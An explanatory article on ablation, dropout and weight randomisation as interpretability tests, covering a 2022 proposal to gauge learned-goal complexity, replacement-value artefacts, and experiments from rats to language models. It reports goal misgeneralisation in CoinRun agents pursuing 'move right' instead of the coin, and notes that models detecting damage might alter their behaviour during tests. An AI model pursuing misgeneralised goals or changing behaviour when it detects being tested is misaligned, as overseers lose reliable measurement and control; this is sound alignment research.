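# Ablation and random weight corruption as tests of whether a network's behaviour depends on many neurons or few

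## What the test asks and where the idea comes from

Ablation and random weight corruption are two ways of damaging a trained neural network to find out how much of it a behaviour depends on. A researcher picks a behaviour that can be scored, such as the share of pictures the network labels correctly, then disables parts of the network and scores the behaviour again. If the score collapses after a few parts are disabled, the behaviour depended on those parts. If the score holds up after many are disabled, either the behaviour never used most of them or the remaining parts could make up for their loss. Much of the method's difficulty is in telling these two explanations apart.

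### The parts of a network

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers. Its neurons sit in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes on to the next layer. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, an early network built to turn spelling into speech. Letters enter through 203 input neurons, 80 neurons in a middle layer transform them, and 26 output neurons give the sound. If a neuron's sum is E, its activation is 1/(1 + e^(−E)), a number between 0 and 1. The network has 18,629 weights, including biases.

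Training sets the network's weights, which start as small random numbers. A program compares the network's output with the correct answer, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error (the loss), adjusts the weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. Nobody decides what a neuron in the middle layer will do, so researchers have to run experiments to find out.

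The experiments here damage the network in a few ways. Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, most simply zero. Dropout sets each neuron to zero with a fixed probability. A random reset overwrites chosen weights with random values and then runs the network without retraining it.

### The 2022 proposal

StefanHex and Julian_R (2022) suggested using damage of this kind as a rough gauge of how complex a learned goal is, in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a post on the forum LessWrong. StefanHex is Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. The post came out of a conversation between the two at the Human-aligned AI Summer School. It is about reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and training adjusts its weights so that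 it collects more reward. Several different goals can fit everything an agent does in training. They wanted to know which one it ends up with, and whether training favours the simple ones.

Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game. In the original version, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles, some of them moving, stand in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin brings reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels of this kind for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training had not discouraged this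 because the coin was always at the end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

The agent's goal is less clear than that summary implies. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the end". It also didn't ignore the coin completely, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), found a similarly small gap. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, though the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The network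 was also capable of learning to seek the coin, as placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results.

StefanHex and Julian_R compared "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level" and guessed that a network could encode the shorter goal with fewer neurons. They reasoned that a more complex goal places more conditions on a network's weights. If a network had only three weights, every possible network would be a point in three-dimensional space, and the networks that pursue a given goal would form a surface if the goal fixed one weight, or a line if it fixed two. Real networks have vastly more weights, but a simple goal still leaves more of them free. It therefore has a larger solution volume, meaning that more of the space of possible weights around the trained network works nearly as well. Training moves through this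 space in small, partly random steps, and they expected it to run into a surface sooner than a line. They therefore suspected that an agent by default picks up the simplest goal that succeeds in training.

The post also draws on other games from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In one, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and shields protect it. The training runs are short, so monsters are present for most of them. In longer runs the agent keeps collecting shields after the last monster is gone, as if it had learned "collect apples and shields" without the condition "while there are monsters". In another game, an agent chops trees that grow back faster when more of them are standing. Early in training it chops any tree it can reach, but later it chops only when more than six remain. The tree game is mixed evidence, since the simple behaviour came first but did not last once a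 more complex one earned more reward.

The damage test is the last step of the argument. A network inside a large solution volume should tolerate changes to its weights. A complex goal should rely on a larger share of the neurons, so giving random values to a random set of neurons should break a complex goal more often than a simple one. StefanHex and Julian_R suggested this test for someone else to try, along with a more direct one, which was to perturb and retrain a few hundred copies of a network and study the shape of the region where they settle. They had no time to run either, and they called the damage test "only a very indirect test" that many other properties of a network would influence.

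### Where the chain is weak

In a footnote, they pointed out a gap between goals and policies. A goal is what an agent's behaviour aims at across situations. The weights encode a policy, the full mapping from what the agent observes to what it does, and damage acts on the policy. They assumed that simple goals generally allow simple policies, while complex goals have only complex ones. CoinRun shows how much a policy's complexity can depend on things other than the goal. Whether the agent's goal is the coin or the right-hand wall, it has to recognise enemies and time its jumps, and those skills presumably take up far more of the network than the difference between the two goals does. A reset that ruins the agent's jumping ends the run under either goal.

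Whether training picks the simplest goal is a separate question, and the evidence since 2022 is mixed. Simplicity is one influence among several. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger experiment, with over 100 training sequences and more than 250 test environments, and found that agents usually favoured shape over colour. It is hard to see how counting the weights needed for "yellow" and for "line" would have predicted either result, let alone both. Brown and Young also trained agents on one object and then on another, and the preference for the first object's features persisted after the second round. The order of training therefore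 affects what agents pursue, which a theory about the size of solution volumes does not obviously account for. The agents that Dorn et al. studied in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often for no reason the researchers could find.

So a perfect measure of complexity would still not reveal which goal an agent had learned. But the damage test can work even if training has no bias towards simplicity, provided that complex goals rely on more neurons and that relying on more neurons makes a behaviour fragile.

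### Two meanings of "spread across the network"

The second of those conditions is ambiguous. A behaviour can be spread across many neurons in the sense that it needs every one of them. Each is then a necessary neuron, one whose loss alone breaks the behaviour, and the more of them there are, the easier the behaviour is to break. The 2022 proposal relies on this sense. But people also call a behaviour spread out when many neurons carry the same function, so that the others suffice when one is lost. This is redundancy, and it makes the behaviour harder to break as more neurons share the function.

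The predictions are far apart if damage knocks out each neuron independently with a probability of 5% and a behaviour either works or fails.

| How the behaviour uses neurons | Neurons in use | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all necessary | 10 | 60% |
| 100 neurons, all necessary | 100 | 0.6% |
| 100 functions, each with two interchangeable neurons | 200 | 78% |

The behaviour that uses the most neurons also withstands damage best. Anyone who took this resistance as a sign of a small, simple mechanism would judge the behaviour less complex than the ten-neuron one, although it performs ten times as many functions. The figures are only an illustration, since real networks mostly lose performance gradually and their neurons do not come in neat pairs. But resistance to damage can be mistaken for simplicity in real networks too.

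Fragility is easier to interpret than robustness. If damage to a handful of neurons reliably breaks a behaviour, the behaviour depended on something in that handful. If the behaviour survives, the damaged neurons may have been idle or may have had backups. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, review experiments on image classifiers in which most neurons could be ablated individually with little effect on accuracy. These results show that not every neuron in such a network is necessary, but they do not show whether the dispensable neurons were idle or had backups.

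Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that a single neuron often helps encode several unrelated concepts, so removing it can impair behaviours unrelated to the one the experimenter is studying.

### Rats, mazes and NETtalk

Brain researchers faced the same ambiguity decades earlier. The psychologist Karl Lashley removed parts of rats' cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and measured how well the rats coped with mazes. He coined two terms, quoted in W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of any intact part to take over the functions of lost parts, which is close to redundancy. Mass action is the rule that the efficiency of a complex function may fall in proportion to the extent of the injury. By 1950, according to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram*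 (2001), Lashley had concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, a view that later researchers disputed.

Lashley also asked whether brain damage impairs complex tasks more than simple ones, which is nearly the 2022 prediction applied to rats instead of agents. His 1929 results, listed in Lashley and Wiley's *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1933), seemed to show that it does. Among rats that had learned a maze before surgery, the size of the injury had no correlation with retention of a maze with one blind alley, but a correlation of 0.51 for a maze with eight. Among rats that learned after surgery, the hardest of three mazes was 20.6 times as difficult as the easiest, compared with 6.5 times for healthy rats. But the mazes differed in their general plan as well as in their number of blind alleys. Lashley and Wiley therefore built four mazes to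 a single plan, with 4, 8, 12 and 16 blind alleys, and trained 127 injured rats and 60 healthy ones. The injured rats made roughly 11, 14, 12 and 11 times as many errors as the healthy ones, so their impairment relative to healthy rats no longer increased with complexity.

These rats were injured before they learned, whereas the network test damages a network after training. The 1929 retention figures are closer to the network test, but they come from the badly matched mazes. The 1933 experiment provided a good early example of a damage curve, which plots performance against the amount destroyed. Nearly all the injured rats ran a fifth maze, where errors rose smoothly with the size of the injury, with no threshold. In the fitted curve, errors double with about every ten percentage points of cortex destroyed.

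Connectionists, who from the 1980s modelled thought with networks of simple units, adopted the experiment. According to Millière and Buckner, early researchers often disabled neurons at random to demonstrate graceful degradation, a gradual decline like that of an injured brain. Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged NETtalk by adding a random amount to every weight. Amounts between −0.5 and 0.5 had little effect, although they shifted each weight by 0.25 on average and the average weight was only 0.8 in size. Larger amounts degraded the speech gradually, and a badly damaged network relearned much faster than it had first learned. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that no single connection or neuron was essential. Adding noise to every weight is weak support for that conclusion because it removes nothing, and a network could pass the test even if every weight were necessary, as long as none had to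 be exact. They also used the result to estimate that training has to set each weight to a precision of about four bits, or sixteen possible values.

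## Silencing neurons: ablation and dropout

The noise that Sejnowski and Rosenberg added to NETtalk took nothing out of the network. Ablation does take something out, and a trial has four steps. The researcher chooses some neurons, chooses a value to put in place of their activations, runs the network on a set of inputs, and scores the behaviour. The program computes everything up to the chosen neurons as usual, overwrites their activations, and computes the rest of the network from the overwritten values. The weights don't change, so lifting the override restores the original network, and the researcher can try thousands of masks on it. (A mask is the particular set of neurons that one trial damages.)

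Researchers often ablate components larger than one neuron. In transformers, the design behind most language models, these are often attention heads, which move information between words, or MLP blocks, which are groups of ordinary neurons that process each word separately.

Choosing a value to replace a silenced neuron's activation is awkward because later neurons must include some value in their sums, and they respond to it as they would to any other activation.

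### Four replacement values

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to 0, which shows what happens when the neuron is silent. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the network. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs. This keeps the neuron's usual level but removes its variation, so it shows whether the network uses that variation. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another, randomly chosen input, and shows how the network performs when the neuron carries a realistic signal about the wrong input. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), uses whichever constant gives the lowest loss. It shows how well the rest of the network could perform with no information from that neuron.

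Whether a neuron looks essential can depend on whether its output is replaced with zero or with its mean. Suppose a neuron's output stays near 5 whatever the network's input, and feeds a ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The weight between them is 2 and the unit's bias is −9, so the unit normally receives 2 × 5 − 9 = 1 and outputs 1. Zeroing the neuron changes the unit's input to −9, so the unit outputs 0. If the network needs that unit, the neuron now looks essential, although it carries no information about the network's input and only acts as an extra bias. Replacing the neuron's output with its mean, 5, leaves the unit's input at 1 and correctly shows no damage.

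Setting the neuron to its mean can also distort the unit's output, for example if the neuron is instead at 0 for half the inputs and at 10 for the other half. The unit then outputs 0 or 11. The mean is still 5, a value that the neuron never takes, and it makes the unit output 1, far below its average of 5.5. The best constant is 7.25, which makes the unit output 5.5. The table gives the average squared error in the unit's output for both neurons.

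| Replacement | Neuron always at 5 | Neuron at 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 60.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 50.5 |
| Value from another input | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best constant | 0 | 30.25 |

The mean is not the best replacement constant here because the ReLU bends at zero. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant when error is measured as squared distance and everything after the component is linear, which is seldom true of a whole network.

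Zero ablation is harmless in this respect if the neurons average about zero, which is easy to check beforehand. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation by silencing the 1% of units most sensitive to a grammatical rule in several language models. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, average activations were around 0.0001 or less, and the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

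### False information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can do harm. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the current input. Spoofing occurs when the new value conveys false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. They imagine a classifier with two possible inputs that relies on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the sensible output is 50% for each label, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the component carries the value from the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

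A researcher who wants to know how far a behaviour depends on a neuron needs to measure the effect of deletion. All four replacements delete the same information, because none of them depends on the current input. The best constant does at least as well as the others, because a resampled value is a random draw from the possible constants, and the average performance over draws cannot beat that of the best one. Any extra damage under another method therefore comes from spoofing.

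Li and Janson measured the extra damage in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something to someone. The model should name John as the recipient. They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks separately, and scored the damage by how far the model's predictions moved from the intact model's. To find the best constant, they started from the mean and adjusted it in small steps, as in training, without changing the model's weights. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage measured by the older methods was spoofing.

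Optimal ablation has limits too. Some spoofing can remain, since every available value may convey something. The fitted constant might also activate a mechanism that the network had not been using for the task. Li and Janson think this unlikely for complex tasks because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity, but their argument offers little reassurance for a damage test, where backup mechanisms are the main concern. The best constant for one component also depends on which others are missing. A test with 500 random masks would need 500 separate fits, so methods that need less computation remain in use. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) applied optimal ablation to circuits, small sets of components thought to account for a behaviour. It improved the match with the full model for some circuits but left large gaps for others.

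Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for how much false information is inserted by writing a value into a neuron. They use pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true, and study neurons that help a language model judge them. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two statements, and d is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one, then writing the value v gives a dose of 2(m − v)/d. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the neutral midpoint, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement.

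Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.5 for a true statement and 4.5 for its false partner. Zeroing the neuron during the true statement gives a dose of −10, which is ten times the signal for "false" that the false statement would produce. Zeroing it during the false statement gives a dose of 10 and strengthens the correct answer. A researcher who averaged over both kinds of statement might see little net damage and conclude that the neuron hardly mattered. Setting the neuron to its mean activation instead would be neutral for this pair. Across pairs it is neutral only on average, because their midpoints vary, and when a pair's two activations are close together, even a small difference between the mean and their midpoint gives a large dose.

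### When the choice changes the result

The choice of replacement value often matters less than these examples suggest when only a few components are damaged. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) knocked out the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school maths problems. The score on those problems fell by about 41% when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and about 36% when means did. General ability barely changed in either case.

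The choice of replacement value matters far more when most of the network is replaced. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the measured effect of removing components differed by at most seven points between zero, mean and resampled values. But when the experiment kept only a circuit and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions survived with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros made the circuit look better because they also removed the components that push against the prediction. Tests that silence a growing share of the neurons move from the first situation to the second, so their results at high levels of damage depend heavily on the replacement value.

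The most harmful replacement value varies between experiments. Zero did the most harm in Li and Janson's experiment, but Morcos et al. found mean replacement more damaging than zero in image classifiers. There are also several ways to substitute a value from another input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried three of them on features of GPT-2, which are patterns of activation that a second network extracts. The first replaced every value, including zeros. The second left zeros alone and swapped positive values only for other positive values, and the third also matched the position in the text. A summary figure for the fifty top-ranked features was 4%, 83% and 87% respectively.

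Part of the damage from ablation may come from the size of the change it makes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this with a control. They mean-ablated the blocks of an image classifier one at a time and recorded the resulting change in each block's output. They then applied the same change in the same place, but with its values shuffled among the channels, which kept its size and removed its relation to what the block had computed. Over 50,000 images and all the blocks of the smallest MambaVision model, the average damage from the real and the shuffled changes differed by less than 0.02 percentage points.

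The control can detect lost content, although that result alone doesn't show it. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, some real ablations lowered performance by up to 4.2 points more than their shuffled versions. MambaVision also had little effect to detect, since removing a single block lowered performance by only 0.34 points on average. The control takes little enough compute to run alongside any ablation, and without it, researchers could easily mistake a fragile location in the network for an important component.

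The size of the change also helps explain why resampling a neuron's value tends to do more harm than replacing it with the mean. Kousar and Zia point out that two random draws differ by about √2 times as much as one draw differs from the average. Squaring that factor gives the twofold difference between 30.25 and 60.5 in the table above.

### Dropout as a test

Ablation usually targets particular neurons, while dropout silences neurons at random. Dropout began as a training method, and researchers normally switch it off after training, but applying it to a trained network tests how much random damage changes the network's behaviour. At a dropout rate of p, the program usually also divides the surviving activations by 1 − p. An activation a then becomes 0 with probability p and a/(1 − p) otherwise, so its average is still a. Without this rescaling, the signal reaching the next layer would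 shrink by a fraction p on average, and the network might fail for that reason alone.

Rescaling preserves only the average input to the next layer. At a dropout rate of 10%, the activation of the neuron that always sits at 5 becomes 0 or 5.56, so the ReLU unit receives −9 or 2.11, which still averages 1. But the unit now outputs 0 or 2.11, which averages 1.9, nearly twice what it should be. The test therefore has the same artefact as zero ablation, and it also amplifies every surviving activation. Li and Janson argue that training with dropout makes zero a fairer replacement, because later layers learn to treat it as a sign that a component is missing. However, such training also encourages redundancy.

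Many language models have had no such training. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) dropped just 1% of the outputs of the higher MLP blocks while a model generated answers to common-sense questions, and accuracy fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used much higher dropout rates, but applied them only to one short sentence in the prompt and left the rest of the computation undamaged. They then asked easy questions, such as which of two sentences was about animals. Their eight models, with 8 to 36 billion weights, still answered at least 95% of these correctly at dropout rates of 46% to 86%, depending on the model. A tolerated dropout rate therefore means little unless we know where and for how long the dropout was applied, and how difficult the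 task was.

In the same experiment, Fornasiere and colleagues asked each model which of two sentences they had perturbed. Every model could reach an accuracy of about 80% or more, and most reached 100%. This complicates tests on capable models, because a model that can detect damage could in principle change its behaviour in response, and the score would not separate that change from the direct effect of the lost neurons.

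Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, ran 19 much smaller transformers with 100 random masks each. At a dropout rate of 10%, ten of them lost accuracy. The worst fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, about the score expected from guessing, since the questions had two equally common answers. They also report that heavy dropout cut accuracy by 27 points on factual questions but by only one point on common-sense reasoning, and suggest that memory relies on representations that dropout disrupts. But the reasoning scores were poor to begin with. Even the five best models scored between 46% and 67% under mild dropout, so most of these models had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

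### Fresh masks and fixed masks

A classifier runs once per picture, but an agent runs its network at every step. Anyone testing an agent with dropout must therefore either draw a new mask at each step or keep one mask for the whole episode. The same choice arises when training networks that read a sequence one item at a time. Standard dropout draws a new mask at every call, as *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) explains, whereas Gal and Ghahramani kept one mask for the entire sequence in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) reports little practical difference between the two methods for training one common kind of sequence network, but they can lead to opposite conclusions when used to measure damage.

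Drawing a fresh mask at each step adds noise that partly averages out. Over T steps, the average of a neuron's rescaled activation typically differs from its true value a by a × √(p/((1 − p)T)). For a neuron at 5 and a dropout rate of 5%, that is about 1.15 after one step and 0.11 after a hundred. Under a fixed mask, the same neuron stays at either 0 or 5.26 for all hundred steps. A fixed mask is a lesion, like the ones Lashley made in his rats, and its effect does not average out over time.

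Averaging helps only if the effects of the behaviour add up over time. Suppose an agent has one necessary neuron, and the dropout rate is again 5%. If the agent only has to keep moving right, fresh masks make it lose about one step in twenty and arrive a little late, while fixed masks stop it completely in 5% of episodes. Now suppose it has to make twenty jumps, each of which needs the neuron at one particular moment, and missing any jump is fatal. It still survives 95% of episodes with fixed masks, but only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, with fresh masks.

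The number of necessary neurons is the same in all these cases, but the number of moments at which a lapse is fatal differs. With fresh masks, a longer or more dangerous level therefore makes a behaviour appear to rely on more of the network. Fixed masks are better for measuring how many neurons a behaviour needs.

Fixed masks also require more computation. A hundred episodes under one mask reveal a lot about that mask but very little about the next, so the test needs many masks as well as many episodes. Reusing the same masks for each behaviour removes some of the chance variation from the comparison. *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does something similar in training. The method stores each mask with the action the agent took and reapplies it when updating the weights, so that any change in the output comes from the weights and not from a different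 mask.

### Partial injury in a model moth

Ablation silences a neuron completely, whereas damaged neurons in a brain often keep working, though badly. Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018), in *Built to Last*, compared the two kinds of injury in a computer model of the moth's sense of smell. They modelled partial injury on swellings in nerve fibres that weaken signals. Among the injured neurons, 15% carried on as normal, 35% fired at half their rate, 35% fell silent, and 15% lost the stronger part of their signal and kept about 70% of it. Overall, the injured neurons lost about 57% of their signal. Silencing one neuron should therefore do as much harm as partially injuring about 1.75 neurons (1/0.57), and silencing 20% of a population should match a partial injury to 35% of it.

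This conversion worked for the roughly 30,000 receptor neurons in the antennae, but the model's design nearly guaranteed that. The next stage averages the receptors' signals in groups of about 500, and the model represents each group as a single averaged neuron and converts partial injury into the equivalent amount of ablation before applying it. The next set of connections is more informative because the model simulates its neurons individually, with about five for each of 60 processing units. There, ablation did only about half as much harm, relative to partial injury, as the conversion predicted. Delahunt and colleagues measured this at the final output neuron, using more than 60 simulated moths for each type and level of injury.

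They suggest that partial injury did more harm because it spread a weaker distortion over more neurons. Whether that is worse depends on how later neurons respond to their inputs. Suppose a later neuron fires if either of two inputs reaches 0.8, and both are normally 1. Silencing one input has no effect, but halving both stops the neuron from firing. If it instead needs both inputs to reach 0.4, silencing one stops it and halving both does not. These differences tend to average out across hundreds of interchangeable neurons, but with a handful of specialised ones, how well a network tolerates silencing neurons is a poor guide to how well it tolerates weakening them.

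## Overwriting weights with random values

An experimenter can damage a network in smaller steps by corrupting weights than by damaging whole neurons, because a neuron can have thousands of incoming weights and the experimenter can corrupt any fraction of them. StefanHex and Julian_R proposed this kind of damage in 2022.

A trial runs much like an ablation, except that the experimenter overwrites the weights themselves and must reload a saved copy of the network afterwards. The new values stay in place for every input, so in an agent the damage acts like a fixed dropout mask. The usual variants differ in which weights change and what replaces them.

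| Damage | New value of a weight w | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing scattered weights | 0 for a random share, w for the rest | Some of every neuron's inputs |
| Zeroing all inputs of a neuron | 0, for the neuron's bias as well | The other neurons, intact |
| Gaussian noise | w plus a random amount | A blurred copy of every weight |
| Re-initialisation | The value from before training | The random starting point |
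| Re-randomisation | A new draw from the distribution that supplied the starting values | Only the typical size of the weights |

Gaussian noise follows a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation sets the typical size of the change to each weight. Re-initialisation and re-randomisation both reset weights to random values, but re-initialisation requires a saved copy of the untrained weights.

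Zeroing all of a ReLU neuron's inputs is the same as zero ablation, since its sum and output both become 0. In NETtalk, a sum of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, so the neuron would have kept sending a constant, half-strength signal.

### One layer at a time in AlexNet

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, damaged AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It has five convolutional layers, in which each neuron is a small grid of weights slid across the picture, followed by three dense layers, in which each neuron takes every activation in the previous layer as input. The intact network had a top-5 accuracy of 0.791, meaning that the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of photographs. Random guessing would score 0.005.

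When Cheney and colleagues zeroed a random half of the weights in AlexNet's first layer, accuracy fell to 0.269. Doing the same to the second layer left accuracy at 0.607, and for layers 3 to 5 it stayed at 0.708 or better. Removing 80% of the weights from either of the first two dense layers reduced the network's accuracy by less than 5%, which is unsurprising because AlexNet was trained with dropout on those layers.

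AlexNet's layers differ greatly in size, so the same percentage of a layer can mean very different numbers of weights. Of the network's 61 million weights, the first layer has about 35,000 and the first dense layer about 38 million. Losing some 17,000 weights from the first layer, or 0.03% of the network, cut accuracy by two-thirds, while losing 30 million from the first dense layer, or half the network, had almost no effect. The number of weights a behaviour can spare therefore depends heavily on which layer they come from. Spreading the damage evenly over the network doesn't solve this, because every layer then loses the same share and the most fragile layer determines the result. Cheney and colleagues first damaged all layers at once, then turned to single layers when they saw how much the layers differed.

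Removing whole neurons did more harm than removing the same share of scattered weights, in every convolutional layer and at nearly every level of damage. Removing half of the first layer's neurons eliminated more than 95% of the accuracy, while removing half of its weights eliminated 66%. A small example suggests why. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs of 1 each. If each weight is zeroed with a probability of one half, the sum falls to about 50, give or take 5, and the neuron still responds to its pattern at half strength. If half of the neurons are removed instead, half of the patterns have no detector left.

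In layers 2 to 5, removing neurons reduced accuracy almost linearly, whereas setting scattered weights to zero had little effect until most of the weights were zero. Cheney and colleagues interpret this as a sign that each neuron in those layers has several inputs carrying much the same information. The first layer takes raw pixels as input and may not have this redundancy.

Early layers are not always the most fragile. Cheney and colleagues also added noise to VGG-16, a deeper classifier, with a standard deviation equal to that of each layer's weights. Noise in the second of its sixteen layers reduced the network's accuracy by only 3.6%, less than noise in some later layers did.

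### Re-initialisation against re-randomisation

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, separated what training put into a layer from what was already there by saving the network's random starting weights. Their simplest network had three layers of 256 neurons and an output layer, and learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. After training, they replaced the weights of one layer at a time. Replacing any layer's weights with new random values (re-randomising) reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Restoring the saved starting weights (re-initialising) did similar harm only in the first layer. The other layers worked about as well with their starting weights as with their trained ones.

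Both replacements are random numbers from the same distribution, unrelated to digits, so the difference must come from the particular draw. The other layers were trained alongside the initial weights. Suppose neuron 12 in a randomly initialised layer happens to respond to loops, and the next layer learns to use that response as a sign of a 6 or an 8. Restoring the initial weights restores something close to neuron 12's old response. A new draw makes neuron 12 respond to something unrelated, but the next layer still uses its response as a sign of a 6 or an 8.

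Re-initialisation therefore shows whether the network needs what training added to a layer, while re-randomisation shows whether it needs that layer's particular weights, learned or not. The 2022 proposal calls for random values, which in this network would make every layer look essential, including those where training had added almost nothing useful. Re-initialisation is the better gauge of how much a network has learned. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that layers that can be re-initialised without much harm reduce the trained network's effective number of weights, and so its complexity.

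They call a layer critical if resetting it ruins performance. On MNIST, the upper layers became more robust as the network got wider. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs that is harder to classify, the trend was the same but weaker. So a network with spare capacity seems to leave more of its layers close to random, and a harder task seems to make it use more of them.

Their results on ResNets allow a rougher comparison of the effects of task and architecture. A ResNet is a deep image classifier made of blocks. Each block adds its output to a copy of its input, and this "skip connection" lets the signal bypass a damaged block. The table gives the average rise in the error rate, in percentage points, after re-initialising a single block. ImageNet is the collection of photographs that AlexNet was trained on. The averages leave out the first block of each stage, where the skip connection is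 not a plain copy.

| Network | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| ResNet101 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| ResNet152 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Each block mattered about three times as much on the harder task, a change in the direction the 2022 proposal predicts. But going from 50 layers to 152 changed the figures by a factor of six or seven on the same task. If two behaviours are compared in networks of different depths, the difference in the figures could easily come from the depth.

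Resetting layers one at a time also doesn't show whether a network can do without all of them together. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually robust layers of a deep network at once, performance collapsed. They got much better results by leaving a trained layer between the reset ones, and with a suitable choice of layers they could reset about half of the network at once.

The collapse shows that the trained network uses those layers, but a network can use far more than its task requires. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet152 again on CIFAR10 with the same blocks missing from the start, and its error rate was 9.2%, against 8.5% for the full network. Training had found another solution. On ImageNet, removing the blocks raised the error rate from 31.7% to 41.5%. Keeping the blocks but leaving them random throughout training recovered more than half of that loss, with an error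 rate of 35.8%.

Later work has extended the result beyond these image classifiers. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) lists transformers among the architectures in which researchers have found the same division into robust and critical layers. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reset one MLP block at a time in pretrained transformers. The first block mattered far more than any other, and the paper credits skip connections with reducing the damage in later blocks. It calls this "reinitializing", but the new weights came from a standard starting distribution, so in Zhang and colleagues' terms it was re-randomisation. This distinction is worth checking in any paper on the subject because the two methods gave very different results on MNIST. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) likewise found early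 layers more sensitive to randomisation in DistilBERT, a small language model, and one of its two randomising schemes had virtually no effect on the later layers.

### Shifts in mean and variance

A random reset destroys the pattern of the weights, as intended. Unless the experimenter is careful, it also changes their average and spread, which alone may make the network fail. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026) separated the two effects in several language models in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*. They scored the models by perplexity. A perplexity of 9 means the model is about as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among nine equally likely options.

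Weights of similar size in each matrix were first grouped into a few dozen clusters, and every weight was replaced with its cluster's average. In Llama 3.1-8B, this only raised perplexity from 8.64 to 9.08. Millions of weights could then be randomised by changing a few dozen shared values.

In their main test of many layers, they drew new shared values at random but assigned them in order, so the cluster with the largest weights still received the largest value. They worked through the model from the output end towards the input. Randomising only two blocks raised perplexity to more than 100,000 times its starting level in all three models. They then repeated the test, rescaling the replacements to restore each matrix's original mean and standard deviation. If the original weights have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the replacements have μ′ and σ′, each replacement w becomes aw + b,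 where a = σ/σ′ and b = μ − aμ′. With this correction, Llama stayed within 1.6 times its starting perplexity until 56% of its network was random. The much smaller SmolLM2-135M reached five times its starting perplexity at one-third of the network and collapsed at about two-thirds.

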